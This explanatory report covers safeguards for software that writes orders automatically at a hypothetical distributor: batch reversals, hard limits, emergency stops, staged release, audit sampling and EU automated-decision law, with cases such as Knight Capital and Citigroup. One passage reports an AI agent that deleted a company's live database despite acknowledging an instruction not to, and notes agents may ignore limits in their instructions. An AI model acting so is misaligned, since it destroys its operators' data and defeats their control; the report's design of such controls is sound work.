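If a supplier collects its orders at 5 p.m., an order that the software creates at 2 a.m. can wait until 4 p.m. without arriving later. The distributor should set each supplier's release time based on when that supplier collects its orders, and repeat the check for stale data just before release. Its planning software also has to count held orders as on their way, or it will recommend the same goods again after the next forecast.

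If a failed data transfer sets a warehouse's stock to zero, all of its products will look urgent. So rather than let every urgent order skip the queue, the distributor could let a few through each day and send the rest to a buyer.

The distributor can hold payments for longer. If the filter invoice is due in 30 days, paying on the due date gives the distributor a month to notice the surplus. If the supplier offers 2% off for prompt payment, waiting costs €360 on that invoice. On an ordinary €1,500 invoice the discount is €30, while errors cost only €4 on average per unreviewed order, so the distributor should usually take the discount. It could still hold invoices that are far larger than usual for that product.

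### Batch labels and rehearsed reversals

A bad rule or a failed data transfer can produce hundreds of wrong entries in one run. If the software puts the same batch label on every entry from that run, staff can find them all with one search. The label should appear in the transaction system as well as the decision log, so a buyer looking at an order can see which run it came from.

The label shows which entries to examine, but reversing them all without checking would create new errors. Suppose the run with the false stock figures produced 300 orders. Some of those products may really have been running low. A buyer may also have already cut the filter order from 100 cases to nine, so a reversal based on the original quantity would cancel too much. The software should first read the current state of each order, then sort the orders by how far they have progressed. Staff can then start with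 orders that suppliers are about to dispatch and leave those still in the outbox until later.

Reversing orders by hand is often too slow. At ten minutes each, 300 orders take 50 hours, which is more than a week's work for one buyer. A program can do most of this work in minutes, but it can also fail partway through or send a cancellation twice. Each reversal therefore needs its own idempotency key so that it can be repeated safely, as Gray required of database undo.

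The distributor should rehearse these reversals in a test system before it lets the software write without review. It could create 300 orders, confirm some, record deliveries and payments for others, and then try to reverse them all. The rehearsal may show that the software's account can create orders but not cancel them, or that the ledger rejects a reversal because the month has closed. The distributor can also break one of the compensating steps on purpose, as Perera and colleagues rigged the third flight booking, to see whether anyone receives the request for help.

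Rehearsals need repeating when the software changes. Garcia-Molina and Salem pointed out that a saga can't recover from a crash unless the code for its compensating steps has survived too. If an update replaces the program that cancels transport, the distributor may still need the old program to cancel bookings made under the old version, and should keep it until the last of those orders has arrived.

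## Hard limits and emergency stops

The distributor would need more than a week to reverse 300 wrong orders by hand, so it matters how many the software writes before something stops it. The rule layer checks orders one at a time and can approve every order in a bad run. A company therefore also needs limits on the whole stream of writes and a switch that stops them all.

### How losses build up

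The loss from a fault is roughly

wrong writes per hour × loss per wrong write × hours until the writes stop

Suppose the distributor sends its 2,000 orders evenly over a ten-hour day, and a bad rule makes 20% of them wrong. That is 40 wrong orders an hour, each costing €400. The fault costs €480,000 if nobody notices for three days, or 30 working hours, but €32,000 if the writes stop after two hours.

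The distributor can't foresee every fault, but a limit can shorten the time a fault continues by stopping the writes before anyone knows what is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold can't replace that limit, because a model with false stock figures may give 300 bad orders high confidence scores. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) treats the threshold and a ceiling on the damage from one action as separate controls, and argues that neither can replace the other.

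### Kinds of limit

The distributor could use five limits, with settings like these:

| Limit | Setting | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | €5,000 | €18,000 of filters | Hundreds of wrong orders for €1,000 |
| Total value in a day | €3.9 million | Excessive quantities across many products | The wrong goods at the usual total |
| Number of orders in an hour | 300 | A program that keeps repeating its orders | A few very large orders |
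| Change from the last value | Three times the last quantity | Cases ordered instead of single units | A value that creeps up a little each time |
| Orders sent against decisions approved | One order per decision | Duplicates, and orders nobody approved | A bad decision carried out exactly |

Trading firms have long used limits like these. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry body FIA, recommends that software reject an order if nobody has set a size limit for that product. The distributor's software should likewise send the first order for a new product to a buyer if no limit has been set, instead of allowing any amount. The FIA guidance also counts orders that are still waiting, because they could all go through, so the distributor should count the orders in its outbox.

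A limit on how much a price can change at once needs a fixed maximum price as well. A program that allowed changes of up to 30% would never have stopped the 27% rises in the price of *The Making of a Fly*. Comparing each price with the one a month earlier would also have stopped the climb.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Regulators have described two trading failures in enough detail to show which limits worked. Neither involved a learned model, but a limit on orders works the same way regardless of what produced them.

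Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the total. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, but didn't retest Power Peg.

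In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, from about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

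Orders that reached the eighth server then activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers had received all their shares. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became over 4 million executions (completed trades), and Knight lost more than $460 million. In the damage formula, that is about 5.3 million executions an hour, an average loss of $115 each, and a duration of three-quarters of an hour. The average execution was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped.

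Knight had controls to catch wrong orders before they reached the router, but it didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account that collected the surplus trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

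Staff then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Restoring an old version is often the right repair, as with a bad rule table, but Knight should have disconnected the router first. The firm had no clear guidance on when to do that.

Knight had also had a warning the year before, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. When Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, an SEC official advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013).

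### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the unit quantity field instead of the value field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value, but the price feed behind that field was down. The software therefore used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

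A pop-up then presented 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, covered the value of the whole basket but gave no figure because it lacked the price feed. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one button. A final screen showed the remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

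| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading software | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

The trading software was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £62 million. (The figures are rounded.)

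A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk didn't. The limit on a single order was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended. Citigroup had also loosened another limit, which suspended sales of a share after its price moved by a set percentage. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it until after the accident.

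Staff were also supposed to be watching, but one team didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader had found the mistake alone, in a different system that showed the desk's total exposure.

Citigroup then added a hard block of $4 billion per basket in London and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but not one of $580 million, ten times the intended size. The distributor needs tighter limits, because many of its likely errors, such as ordering cases of 12 instead of single units, would make an order about ten times too large.

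### Where limits belong

A limit has to apply at the last step before the write, because a fault can occur at any earlier step. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten trading firms and found that many enforce their limits on internal servers, so that an order over a limit can't leave the firm. At the distributor, the program that calls SAP is the right place for most limits. SAP's approval workflow can also enforce the €5,000 limit in case that program fails.

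The daily total should come from SAP's order records, since buyers and other programs also place orders there. This also protects against mistakes in the rule layer. A cap that added up the values the rule layer approved would have counted the €18,000 filter order as €1,500. Citigroup's screen had a similar weakness, because the value field and the basket warning depended on the same missing prices.

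Staff who can edit the rules shouldn't be able to raise the limits. FIA recommends that people independent of trading manage limits on positions. At the distributor, the finance department could do this. The FCA's review found that at some firms nobody was clearly responsible for some of these controls, so each limit should have a named owner.

Writing a limit into an agent's instructions doesn't enforce it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls such limits best-effort, because agents may ignore or exceed them, and recommends software around the agent that intercepts its actions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. The company had declared a freeze on changes, but nothing in the software enforced it.

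*Bounded Loops* reports the same fault in its own software. The researchers had proved that it would keep agents within a spending limit, then discovered that it wasn't enforcing one. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. If none would, nobody knows whether the limit works. Microsoft suggests testing a limit on deleting user accounts by setting it to a low number, such as three, and then exceeding it. The distributor could do the same in its test system with a daily cap of €5,000.

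Someone may also forget to turn a limit on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling what staff spend on language models, and every new limit in it is on by default for this reason. In the paper's example, the system warns the user at 90% of the allowance and blocks them at 100%.

### Testing a daily cap

The distributor normally orders €3 million of goods a day. Suppose it sets the cap at 1.3 times that, or €3.9 million, and a fault multiplies a fifth of its orders by twelve. The average order is worth 3.2 times as much as usual (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12), so a full day's orders would come to €9.6 million. The software reaches the cap about 40% of the way through the day. By then it has sent about 160 oversized orders, ordering €2.7 million of goods the distributor doesn't need.

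Other limits would stop this fault sooner:

| Limit | When it stops the fault | Oversized orders already sent |
|---|---|---|
| €3.9 million a day | After about four hours | About 160 |
| €600,000 an hour, twice the usual amount | After about 38 minutes | About 25 |
| €5,000 per order | Immediately, for most orders | Only those that should have been under €417 |
| €3.9 million, checked before any order leaves | Before the first order | None |

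The last of these is possible if the orders wait in an outbox. Microsoft does something similar in Entra Connect, which copies changes in a company's staff directory to Microsoft's cloud. By default, if more than 500 deletions are waiting, the software stops before making any of them and emails the company so that an administrator can review the list. The distributor could add up the day's orders at 4 p.m. and hold them all if the total is over €3.9 million.

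A fault that picks the wrong supplier at a normal price would get past all four limits. If it affects a fifth of orders, or 400 a day, the distributor still spends €3 million a day and loses €160,000. A daily cap for each supplier would help if all 400 wrong orders went to the same one. If that supplier usually gets €30,000 a day and has a cap of €90,000, the cap would stop the fault after about 57 wrong orders. If the wrong orders were spread over 200 suppliers, each would get only two extra, so the distributor would instead have to count how many products had changed supplier since their last order and stop ordering if the number was far above normal.

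Slow faults can also get past a cap. Microsoft's service for creating and removing accounts in other applications counts deletions separately in each cycle, so a fault that stays just below the limit in every cycle never triggers it. A cap based on recent totals has a similar problem. If the distributor sets each week's cap at 1.3 times the previous week's average, its orders can grow by 25% a week without reaching the cap and more than double in four weeks.

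### False stops

Some busy days will exceed the cap even when nothing has gone wrong. If the distributor's daily total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, or €300,000, it will exceed €3.9 million about once in three years of working days. With a standard deviation of 15%, it will do so nearly six times a year. Real totals also peak at times such as the weeks before a holiday, and the distributor can raise the cap for those in advance.

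These stops cost little. Suppose customer demand brings the day's orders to €4.2 million. The software reaches the cap after sending 93% of them, leaving about 200 waiting. At the earlier estimate of €1 for each order delayed by a day, the false stop costs about €200 plus someone's time. The 20% fault costs €160,000 a day, so the distributor can afford many false stops to prevent one such day. The time of the stop also helps distinguish a fault from a busy day. Oversized orders would reach the cap by early afternoon even if the day began at ten, while an ordinary busy day would reach it near the end.

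The greater danger is that staff get used to raising the limit without checking first. Microsoft advises companies that often have good reason to delete many accounts to raise the limit instead of turning it off. But any increase should have an end date, or it may stay in place after it is no longer needed, as Citigroup's did.

### Stopping the writes

An emergency stop can apply to only part of a system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes graded circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. They range from slowing a single very active agent to pausing all non-essential activity. The distributor could first send one supplier's orders to a buyer, then pause one warehouse, and stop all automated orders only if the fault is widespread or nobody can tell where it is. FIA likewise describes a kill switch as a last resort, when other measures have failed or aren't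 feasible.

The simplest complete stop is to lock the software's account in SAP. This works even if the decision software no longer responds, but the locked account can't cancel incorrect orders, so the distributor needs a separate account for cancellations. Locking the account also doesn't recall orders that SAP has already saved, so staff need a way to hold those before they reach suppliers. FIA says a limit on the rate of messages should never block a cancellation, so the distributor shouldn't count cancellations towards its limit of 300 orders an hour.

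An untested emergency stop can cause problems. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) used a switch that disables faulty rules in its traffic-filtering system. It had used the switch many times before, but this was the first time on a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a later step failed because it needed the rule's result. For about 25 minutes, websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Cloudflare says it has since finished the work that would have prevented the outage. The distributor should test its stop on every kind of automated write, including writes partway through a multistep process.

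### Queued work and restarting

If the distributor stops its writes for three hours, about 600 orders worth €900,000 will be waiting. Releasing them all at once would exceed the hourly limit of €600,000 and stop the writes again. Some of the orders will also be out of date, and Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against letting long queues of stale requests build up. It is usually safer to discard the waiting orders and run the forecast again with current stock and open orders.

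If the distributor resends anything, its protection against duplicates may have expired. In one type of AWS message queue, that protection lasts only five minutes, according to AWS's *Outage recovery scenarios in Amazon SQS*.

Restarting a system can take longer than repairing the original fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began on 19 October 2025, when a delayed program overwrote new network settings with old ones. The program had checked only once, before the delay, that its settings were current. Engineers restored the settings in under three hours. Another system then had to reconnect to a very large number of servers, but its attempts timed out and rejoined the queue until it could make no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new work and restarted selected machines, and reconnecting all the servers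 took another three hours.

AWS also turned off the faulty automation worldwide and promised to fix the fault and add further protections before turning it back on. The distributor should set similar conditions for a restart. Staff should know the cause, have tested the repair, and have a list of the wrong orders already sent. If they can't find the cause, they can still let the software prepare orders, provided that buyers check them against fresh stock figures before approving them.

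Anyone in purchasing or the warehouse should be able to stop the writes, but restarting them should require two named people, neither of whom made the change that caused the fault. FIA says a trader shouldn't be able to override a stop that a futures broker has imposed. Purchasing staff will press for a quick restart because products are running out, and after several days they may be right. But holding all 2,000 orders for one day costs the distributor about €2,000, and the 20% fault would cost it that much in under eight minutes.

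## Releasing automation in stages and checking it afterwards

Limits and emergency stops catch large faults, but most of the distributor's wrong orders are of ordinary size and pass every limit. The distributor's estimate that 1% of high-scoring orders are wrong also remains a guess until the software has run in the real business. The distributor can test that guess in stages by replaying past cases, running the software alongside its buyers, letting the software write a small share of orders, and then increasing that share.

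### Replaying past cases

The replay used to test a rule change can also compare the software's decisions with what happened later. This takes little effort, and a year of history covers seasons that a short trial would miss. The replay must give the software only the data that existed at the time of each decision. If someone corrected a stock count a week later, the replay has to use the original, incorrect count.

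Historical records show only the results of decisions that people made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted software to approve small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the software would refuse, the repayment records showed who was right, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the software would approve.

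Suppose the distributor wants software to decide which workshops can buy on credit. The software would approve 700 of 1,000 past applicants. Staff approved 600 of those 700, of whom 30 never paid. Staff refused the other 100, who might all have paid or all defaulted, so the default rate among the software's 700 could be anything from 4.3% to 18.6%. If the software would still be worth using at 18.6%, the distributor can move to the next stage. Otherwise, it needs to find out more about applicants like those 100.

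Replays of stock orders leave fewer gaps, because the warehouse recorded its sales whether or not a buyer placed a particular order. The remaining gaps come from products that sold out.

### Why agreement with past decisions is a poor test

It is tempting to measure how often the software agrees with what buyers decided. Take the earlier assumptions that buyers catch 60% of the 60 wrong orders a day and refuse 2% of the 1,940 good ones. Three imaginary approvers would score like this:

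| Approver | Agreement with the buyers | Wrong orders let through | Good orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 96.3% | 60 | 0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the buyers exactly | 100% | 24 | 39 |

The test gives nearly the same score to an approver that makes no mistakes and one that approves without checking, and it gives a higher score to one that repeats the buyers' own mistakes. Software that agreed perfectly with Michigan's investigators would have averaged people's wages over the quarter, as the investigators did.

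People also disagree with one another. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether agents had complied with the same written policy. They agreed in 65% of cases at first and 74% in a later round. Both called most cases compliant, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.3 in the later round.

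The distributor should therefore score the software against results, such as two months of sales, where it has them. Where it has no results, two buyers can judge each case independently without seeing the software's decision, and a third can settle any disagreement and write down why. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats human labels as part of a measuring instrument that can itself be faulty, and calls for repeated human audits of the measurements. The sample should include cases where the software and the original buyer agreed, since both could have been wrong.

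### Running alongside people

In a shadow run, the software processes live cases but only logs what it would have done, while buyers keep making the decisions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of gradual release because tests on stored data can't fully predict live behaviour. The distributor might discover that its stock figures arrive two hours after the forecast runs, or that a tenth of suppliers have no status on record. It can also send the shadow orders to SAP's test system and check their units and prices. The software's account must have no access to the live system. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers.

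A shadow run can't show the effects of the software's own decisions. If the software would order 100 valves on Monday but a buyer orders 60, the software's Tuesday calculation starts from the stock position the buyer created. A fault that builds up over several of the software's own orders, like the shrinking sealant forecasts, would not appear.

The distributor could run the software in shadow mode for a month, have people check 1,000 randomly chosen orders that would have gone out unreviewed, and allow at most 15 errors. Software with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time, and software with a rate of 2% only about 16%. A wrong unit or price in the test system should delay the release even if the total is within the limit, because the same mistake will recur with every order for that product.

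Many companies stop at about the stage where agents can read data but not change it. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, and six of them limited their agents to read-only access. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that if agents can modify records, a shadow run or having a person approve each action may be more suitable than live execution.

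### Writing a small share of orders

Software engineers call a partial, time-limited release a canary. Suppose the distributor has 1,600 high-scoring orders a day and lets the software send 5% of them, or 80, without review. Suppliers now respond, goods arrive and invoices come in. If a fault makes a fifth of the orders wrong, 16 wrong orders go out each day, compared with 320 under a full release.

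The distributor should choose products at random and keep all orders for one product in the same group. If the software and a buyer took turns ordering the same valve, each would be reacting to stock levels left by the other. The two groups should also run at the same time, because comparing this month with last month would mix the effect of the software with that of the season. Google adds that each group's figures must be kept separate. In its example, a release that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic adds one percentage point to the overall error rate, which is easy to overlook.

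The software's group will probably contain more wrong orders than the buyers' group, but that alone is no reason to stop the trial, because review also costs money. At the distributor, errors cost an average of €4 per unreviewed order. A reviewed order costs an average of €7.60, made up of €6 for the review and €1.60 for the errors that buyers miss. The trial passes if the software's group has the lower total cost and every order sent matches an approved decision.

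Each stage also has to last long enough. Google recommends at least the time it takes to process one unit of work, and an order isn't finished until the goods have arrived and the supplier has been paid. That might take six weeks. About 2,400 orders would go out in that time, and checking all of them afterwards would cost €480 a day.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* adds that the software shouldn't change during the trial. If the distributor retrains the model halfway through, it should start the trial again. Conditions can change too. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that a new version may have learned from the disturbance it was meant to handle, and that researchers have done little formal work on this problem. For example, a model retrained during a shortage may look good only until the shortage ends.

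*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged release at the digital bank Nubank. The bank's AI agent answers customers who are waiting for a bank card, and it can order a replacement. Nubank tested versions of the agent on conversations and dropped the weak ones. It then released each of ten others to 1% of traffic before expanding to more. Customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions. The versions that did best in the tests also tended to do best with customers, which is a good reason to use such tests to choose which versions to try live.

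A customer may be happy with a replacement card they didn't need, though, so satisfaction doesn't establish accuracy. Gupta, Pacheco and their co-authors also note that a company can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. The distributor could lower its unreviewed error rate in the same way, so it should always report the share of orders automated next to the error rate.

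### Widening the share

Some problems appear only at scale. Eighty orders a day won't fill a warehouse or use up a supplier's stock, so the distributor might raise the automated share to 20%, then 50%, and wait for deliveries at each step. Its limits have to rise with that share. At 5%, the software should order about €120,000 of goods a day, so a cap of €3.9 million would offer no protection.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks that compare updated machines with unchanged ones at each step of a release. If a check fails, the system restores the old version or pauses the release. Some checks skip the smallest groups, which produce too little data to judge. The distributor could likewise check for duplicates and rejected orders at the 5% step and leave slower measures, such as surplus stock, for later steps. Unlike Meta, the distributor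 will still have goods on the way after it restores the old version.

The last stage could automate 95% of orders and always send the remaining 80 a day to buyers. Reviewing those orders costs €480 a day and prevents €192 of losses, a net cost of €288, but it gives the distributor a comparison group and keeps its buyers in practice.

### Sampling after review ends

If a share *p* of writes is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the distributor needs

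*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of writes are wrong, a reviewer must check 299 randomly chosen writes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 50 checks a day, that takes six days. If 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer needs 2,995 checks, which take 60 days.

At the distributor, 1% of orders are normally wrong, so one error means little and the sample has to reveal a change in the error rate. A daily sample of fifty orders usually contains no errors or one. If a broken rule made 20% of orders wrong, the sample would contain about ten. An alarm set at four errors in a day would almost always catch the broken rule on the first day, and would go off by chance less than once in two years.

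A slow decline is much harder to see. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the average number of errors in the daily sample rises from 0.5 to 1. The limit of 15 errors in 1,000 checks would probably reveal this, but 1,000 checks take 20 working days. By then the software has sent 320 extra wrong orders, at a cost of €128,000.

With 200 checks a day, the distributor would need only five days and save €96,000 each time the rate doubled. But the extra checks cost €900 a day, or about €225,000 a year, so they pay for themselves only if the rate doubles at least three times a year. The distributor would do better to check 50 orders on most days and 200 a day for a few weeks after a retraining, a rule change or the introduction of a new product range.

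All of this assumes that the checker can recognise an error immediately. A checker can do that with a wrong pack size, but a poor forecast may look reasonable until two months of sales have come in.

Most checks in a plain random sample also fall on small orders. The distributor can instead make an order's chance of selection proportional to its value. With 50 checks and €2.4 million of unreviewed orders a day, a €4,800 order has a 10% chance of selection and a €240 order has a 0.5% chance. To estimate the total value of wrong orders, the distributor divides the value of each wrong order it finds by that order's chance of selection and adds the results. The result is €48,000 for either order, so each error in the sample represents €48,000 of wrong orders.

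Ten or fifteen of the 50 checks should still be chosen purely at random, or a fault in cheap items could go unnoticed for months. Where value is a poor guide to the possible loss, the distributor should use the possible loss instead. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details has no value of its own but can misdirect every later payment.

Pan and colleagues found two teams already sending an agent's low-confidence cases to experts and randomly checking some of the high-confidence ones. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output. One team, whose agent handled insurance claims, often learned of errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

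### Decisions whose results nobody sees

Sampling can check only orders that exist, so it can't show whether a refused workshop would have paid, or how many customers wanted a product that the software never ordered. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, using the example of bail, where a judge must release defendants before a court can see whether they return. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers misrepresent a credit model's accuracy for all applicants.

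Stripe had this problem with payment fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018 while he worked at Stripe, Manapat describes a model that blocked payments with a fraud score above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same method, and it did much worse. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the second had few examples of it to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says this didn't explain so large a drop.

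The remedy is to let a random share of the blocked payments through. Manapat illustrates it with a million invented payments:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | All | 5,000, chosen at random |
| Fraud among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each payment let through from the high-scoring group stands for 20, so the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. With the same weights, the company can train a new model as if nothing had been blocked and test any number of new thresholds on the same data.

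Letting through a flat 5% of the payments above the blocking threshold wastes money on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting more through just above the threshold, where the model is least sure, and perhaps one in 10,000 at a score of 100. He imagines a risk team granting a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud the company accepts on purpose.

A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of being allowed counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's first estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. A fraudster may also try one card ten times in a row, so the company should allow or block the whole session. Results also come slowly, because Stripe waited about 60 days for cardholders to dispute charges.

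If the distributor's software refuses credit to 200 workshops a month, the distributor could choose ten of them at random and give each a €1,000 limit. It would lose at most €10,000 a month, and after a year it would have 120 results, enough to show whether it is turning away mostly good customers.

Random approval doesn't work for refunds, because paying a claim doesn't reveal whether it was genuine. Instead, a member of staff should investigate a random sample of refusals and contact the customers. Random approval is also wrong for any decision where a single bad approval could do serious harm.

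### Other signals, and who should get them

Samples are slow, so the distributor also needs signals that arrive without anyone checking an order:

| Signal | When it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A shift in scores or in the share of orders sent unreviewed | Within hours | Wrong orders with normal scores |
| Suppliers querying orders | Within days | Suppliers whose software accepts orders automatically |
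| Staff cancelling or reversing entries | Days or weeks | Errors that nobody has noticed |
| Customer complaints | Weeks | Customers who leave without complaining |
| Surplus stock and empty shelves | Weeks or months | Errors that cancel out in the totals |

None of these signals has an obvious alarm level. If reversals fall by half, the software may have improved or staff may have stopped checking, and only the random sample can show which. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government study based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that companies often lack a baseline for normal behaviour and a threshold that triggers a review. Participants also said that people ignore automatic feedback surveys or answer them mainly when they are unhappy. The distributor should record normal levels of each signal during the shadow run and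 the small trial.

Alerts are useless if they reach people who don't read them, as Knight Capital's emails did. Each alert should name the failed check, list the affected orders, and go to both a buyer who knows the products and the person who runs the software. If neither responds within, say, half an hour, the alert should go to a manager. A missing figure should also trigger an alert, because a broken data feed can look like a quiet day.

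Too many alerts will train staff to ignore them. KL and colleagues report that Meta cut its rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. One method was to replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to show its owner what it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Checks also go out of date as the business changes, and most of Meta's teams never altered their initial standard checks. The distributor should therefore choose its standard alarms carefully and revisit them when its product range changes.

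### Bringing review back

One participant in the study by Rao and colleagues complained that it is often unclear what to do once someone has found an anomaly. The distributor should decide in advance, and could use rules like these:

- Four errors in a day's 50 checks stop unreviewed writes for the affected products, or for all products if the cause is unknown.
- Sixteen errors in the last 1,000 checks send the affected product group to buyers while someone investigates.
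- If the sample checks or the main signals have been missing for two days, all orders go to buyers until they return.

Reviewing the high-scoring orders pays if more than 2.5% of them are wrong, but the distributor shouldn't wait for proof of that before reviewing them. Reviewing all 1,600 orders unnecessarily wastes €5,760 a day, while not reviewing them when 20% are wrong costs €67,200 a day more than reviewing would.

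Finding enough reviewers is harder. Reviewing 1,600 orders a day at ten minutes each takes about 33 people, and the distributor's eight buyers are already busy with the other 400. The distributor should therefore plan to hold orders in the outbox, give buyers the largest and most urgent ones first, and go back to the previous version of the model if that version still works. The repaired version is new and has never run live, so the distributor should start it at 5% again.

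## What law and auditors require

The distributor has so far decided where to use its buyers by comparing costs. The law narrows that choice for some decisions, and a company's duties depend on what its software decides. A company that refuses someone credit has duties to that person, while one that orders valves has duties mainly to its supplier and, through its accounts, to its investors. Several of these rules changed in 2026, and others start in 2027.

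### Automated decisions about people in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

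The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it covers a workshop owner who trades under their own name but generally not a limited company. An order for valves isn't a decision about a person.

A company that only produces a score can still fall under Article 22, even if it leaves the decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and argued that its customers made the decisions.

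According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that when a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played that role for OQ and whether an exception applied.

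A rule layer that follows a score is a simpler case. If the distributor's software refuses every applicant who scores below 0.8, no person is involved, and the refusal is plainly automated. If an outside agency supplies the score, it may have made an automated decision too.

Adding a clerk doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the software recommends 200 refusals a month and the clerk reverses four. The clerk then accepts 98% of the recommended refusals, which looks much like "almost all cases". The ruling set no percentage and concerned a score that passed between two companies, so a court might treat an in-house clerk differently. High agreement could also mean that the model is good, but the distributor would need evidence that the clerk considered more than the score. It would have to collect that evidence before anyone complained, because the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition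 that applies whether or not anyone objects.

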